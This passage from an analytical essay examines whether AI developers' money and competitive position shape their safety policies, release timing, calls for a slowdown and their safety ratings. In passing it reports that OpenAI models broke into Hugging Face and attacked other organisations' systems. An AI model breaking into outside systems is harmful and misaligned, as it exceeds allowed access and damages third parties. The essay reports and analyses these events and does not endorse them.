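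Google and xAI have been less patient when behind. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report about six weeks later. Both companies may have run the tests on time and only been slow to write them up. Even so, Google did not wait to release its model until outsiders could read the results, despite its enormous profits.

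### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies also take competition into account. Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced its promise to pause with a narrower one. Time magazine reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Three other developers published policies in 2025 under which rivals' behaviour could affect their own precautions.

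| Developer and date of policy | How rivals can affect its precautions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It promises to delay only if it is ahead and the risk is significant |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may make its own protocols depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
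| Meta, February 2025 | It asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that rivals' models already pose may not count |

OpenAI said it would use its exception only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

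These clauses resemble the slack hypothesis in that they allow less caution when competition is close. But whether they apply depends on a developer's position or its rivals' precautions, not its money, so a company with $100 billion in the bank could use the same exceptions as one that was nearly bankrupt.

Anthropic's condition is also hard to apply when the top developers are so close. In November 2026 the company led on one index by a small margin, but several companies could each reasonably have believed that another was ahead. If they all had the same policy, none would have to delay. Anthropic's managers also decide for themselves whether the condition holds.

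Anthropic's older promise to pause if safeguards were not ready was firmer but never absolute. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but that condition is much harder to meet than being behind on one set of safeguards.

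OpenAI's policy still promises to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" risk level, until the company can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. By late July OpenAI had not said whether it agreed. Nolan reports that the company had deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models, an internal prototype, and barred its researchers from using it. That was a real precaution, but not the company-wide pause that some people might expect from the policy.

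### Calling for a slower race

If slowing down alone means losing ground to rivals, a careful leader should want rules for everyone, but so might a leader that only wants to protect its position. Either motive could explain the 2026 proposals, so what the companies did themselves is better evidence.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a release. He did not yet ask for a limit on the speed of research.

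On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, so signing required very little of their employers.

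Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreements with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, which it has since done, but this doesn't slow development.

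According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all agreed with the essay within hours. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".

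Trent thinks slowing the frontier would protect Anthropic from competition. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was ahead, had just made a profit for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A shared limit on the pace of development would make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader.

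Critics can also point to Amodei's change of mind. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and described AI as "such a glittering prize" that restraint would be very difficult (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Anthropic moved ahead between January and September, so he had more to gain from a slowdown. But the Hugging Face break-in also happened in those months, and he says that AI began advancing much faster. Either these developments or Anthropic's move ahead could have changed his mind.

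Altman and Musk were behind, so a desire to keep a lead can't explain why they agreed. A rule that froze everyone's position would have hurt them. They might have hoped that a slowdown would restrain Anthropic in particular, or expected that no binding rule would follow. Agreeing in public had little downside for any of them.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, have internal teams check the controls, let independent auditors assess them, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

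Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. It also sets no minimum amount of compute for safety. In Gan's racing model, each lab would therefore gain as much as before from going faster, so the accord wouldn't slow the race. The audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

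On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products designed to act more independently. According to Basu, The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started to attack other organisations' systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had enough time and money to act on the warnings.

Anthropic was also speeding up, even as it asked for the industry to slow down. From August to October, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping its researchers. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This acceleration is consistent with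 Amodei's stated fear that the pace was getting out of hand, but until November Anthropic had done little to slow its own development.

Amodei also argues for staying in front because of what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a safety practice, attracts people who value it, and so pushes rivals to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He concedes that this works better for a leader and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

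A practice that attracts enough staff to make up for what the company gives up could still make AI safer, though it isn't a safety margin. It might even spread further than a practice that puts the company at a disadvantage, since rivals would have a selfish reason to copy it. But it can't produce a long delay, because a company that falls behind is likely to lose the staff and customers it hoped to attract.

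### Do richer developers get better safety ratings?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in 2023, has outside experts rate AI companies on safety. The table shows its scores from December 2025, on a scale where 4 is an A and 1 is a D. It also lists the companies' sources of money at the time and Epoch AI's estimates of the compute they used that month.

| Developer | Main source of money | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | Safety score |
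|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors and sales | 1.2 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Private investors and sales | 1.7 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits | 1.6 | 2.08 |
| xAI | Private investors | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | Investors and sales | No estimate | 1.12 |
| Meta | Advertising profits | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | No estimate | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | Profits from other businesses | No estimate | 0.98 |

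The three developers with the most compute have the three best safety scores, but this is weak evidence that resources make companies careful. If compute had nothing to do with safety scores, the five American companies' rankings on the two measures would still match at least this closely about one time in six. The companies also differ in who founded them, how advanced their models are and how much they publish.

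Having their own profits to spend didn't raise companies' scores much either. The two highest scores went to companies that depended on investors. Google and Meta both funded themselves from advertising profits, yet Google scored almost a full grade higher. Alibaba had large profits from other businesses and came last. If retained profit makes developers more patient, other differences between these companies are big enough to hide the effect.

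The ratings depend partly on what companies disclose and promise, so a developer can improve its score by publishing a good policy without delaying anything. The ratings also predate most of the conduct described above. In December 2025 Anthropic still had its promise to pause, and OpenAI's models had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

There are too few companies for any ranking to separate the effects of capital, lead and management. Even if the five American developers ranked in the same order on compute and safety, money might have produced the caution, or the same good managers might have attracted both investors and safety researchers. Following one company through a sudden change in funding would be more informative. Anthropic's public offering is such a change, but its first effects on the company's safety compute and release dates would not appear until 2027.
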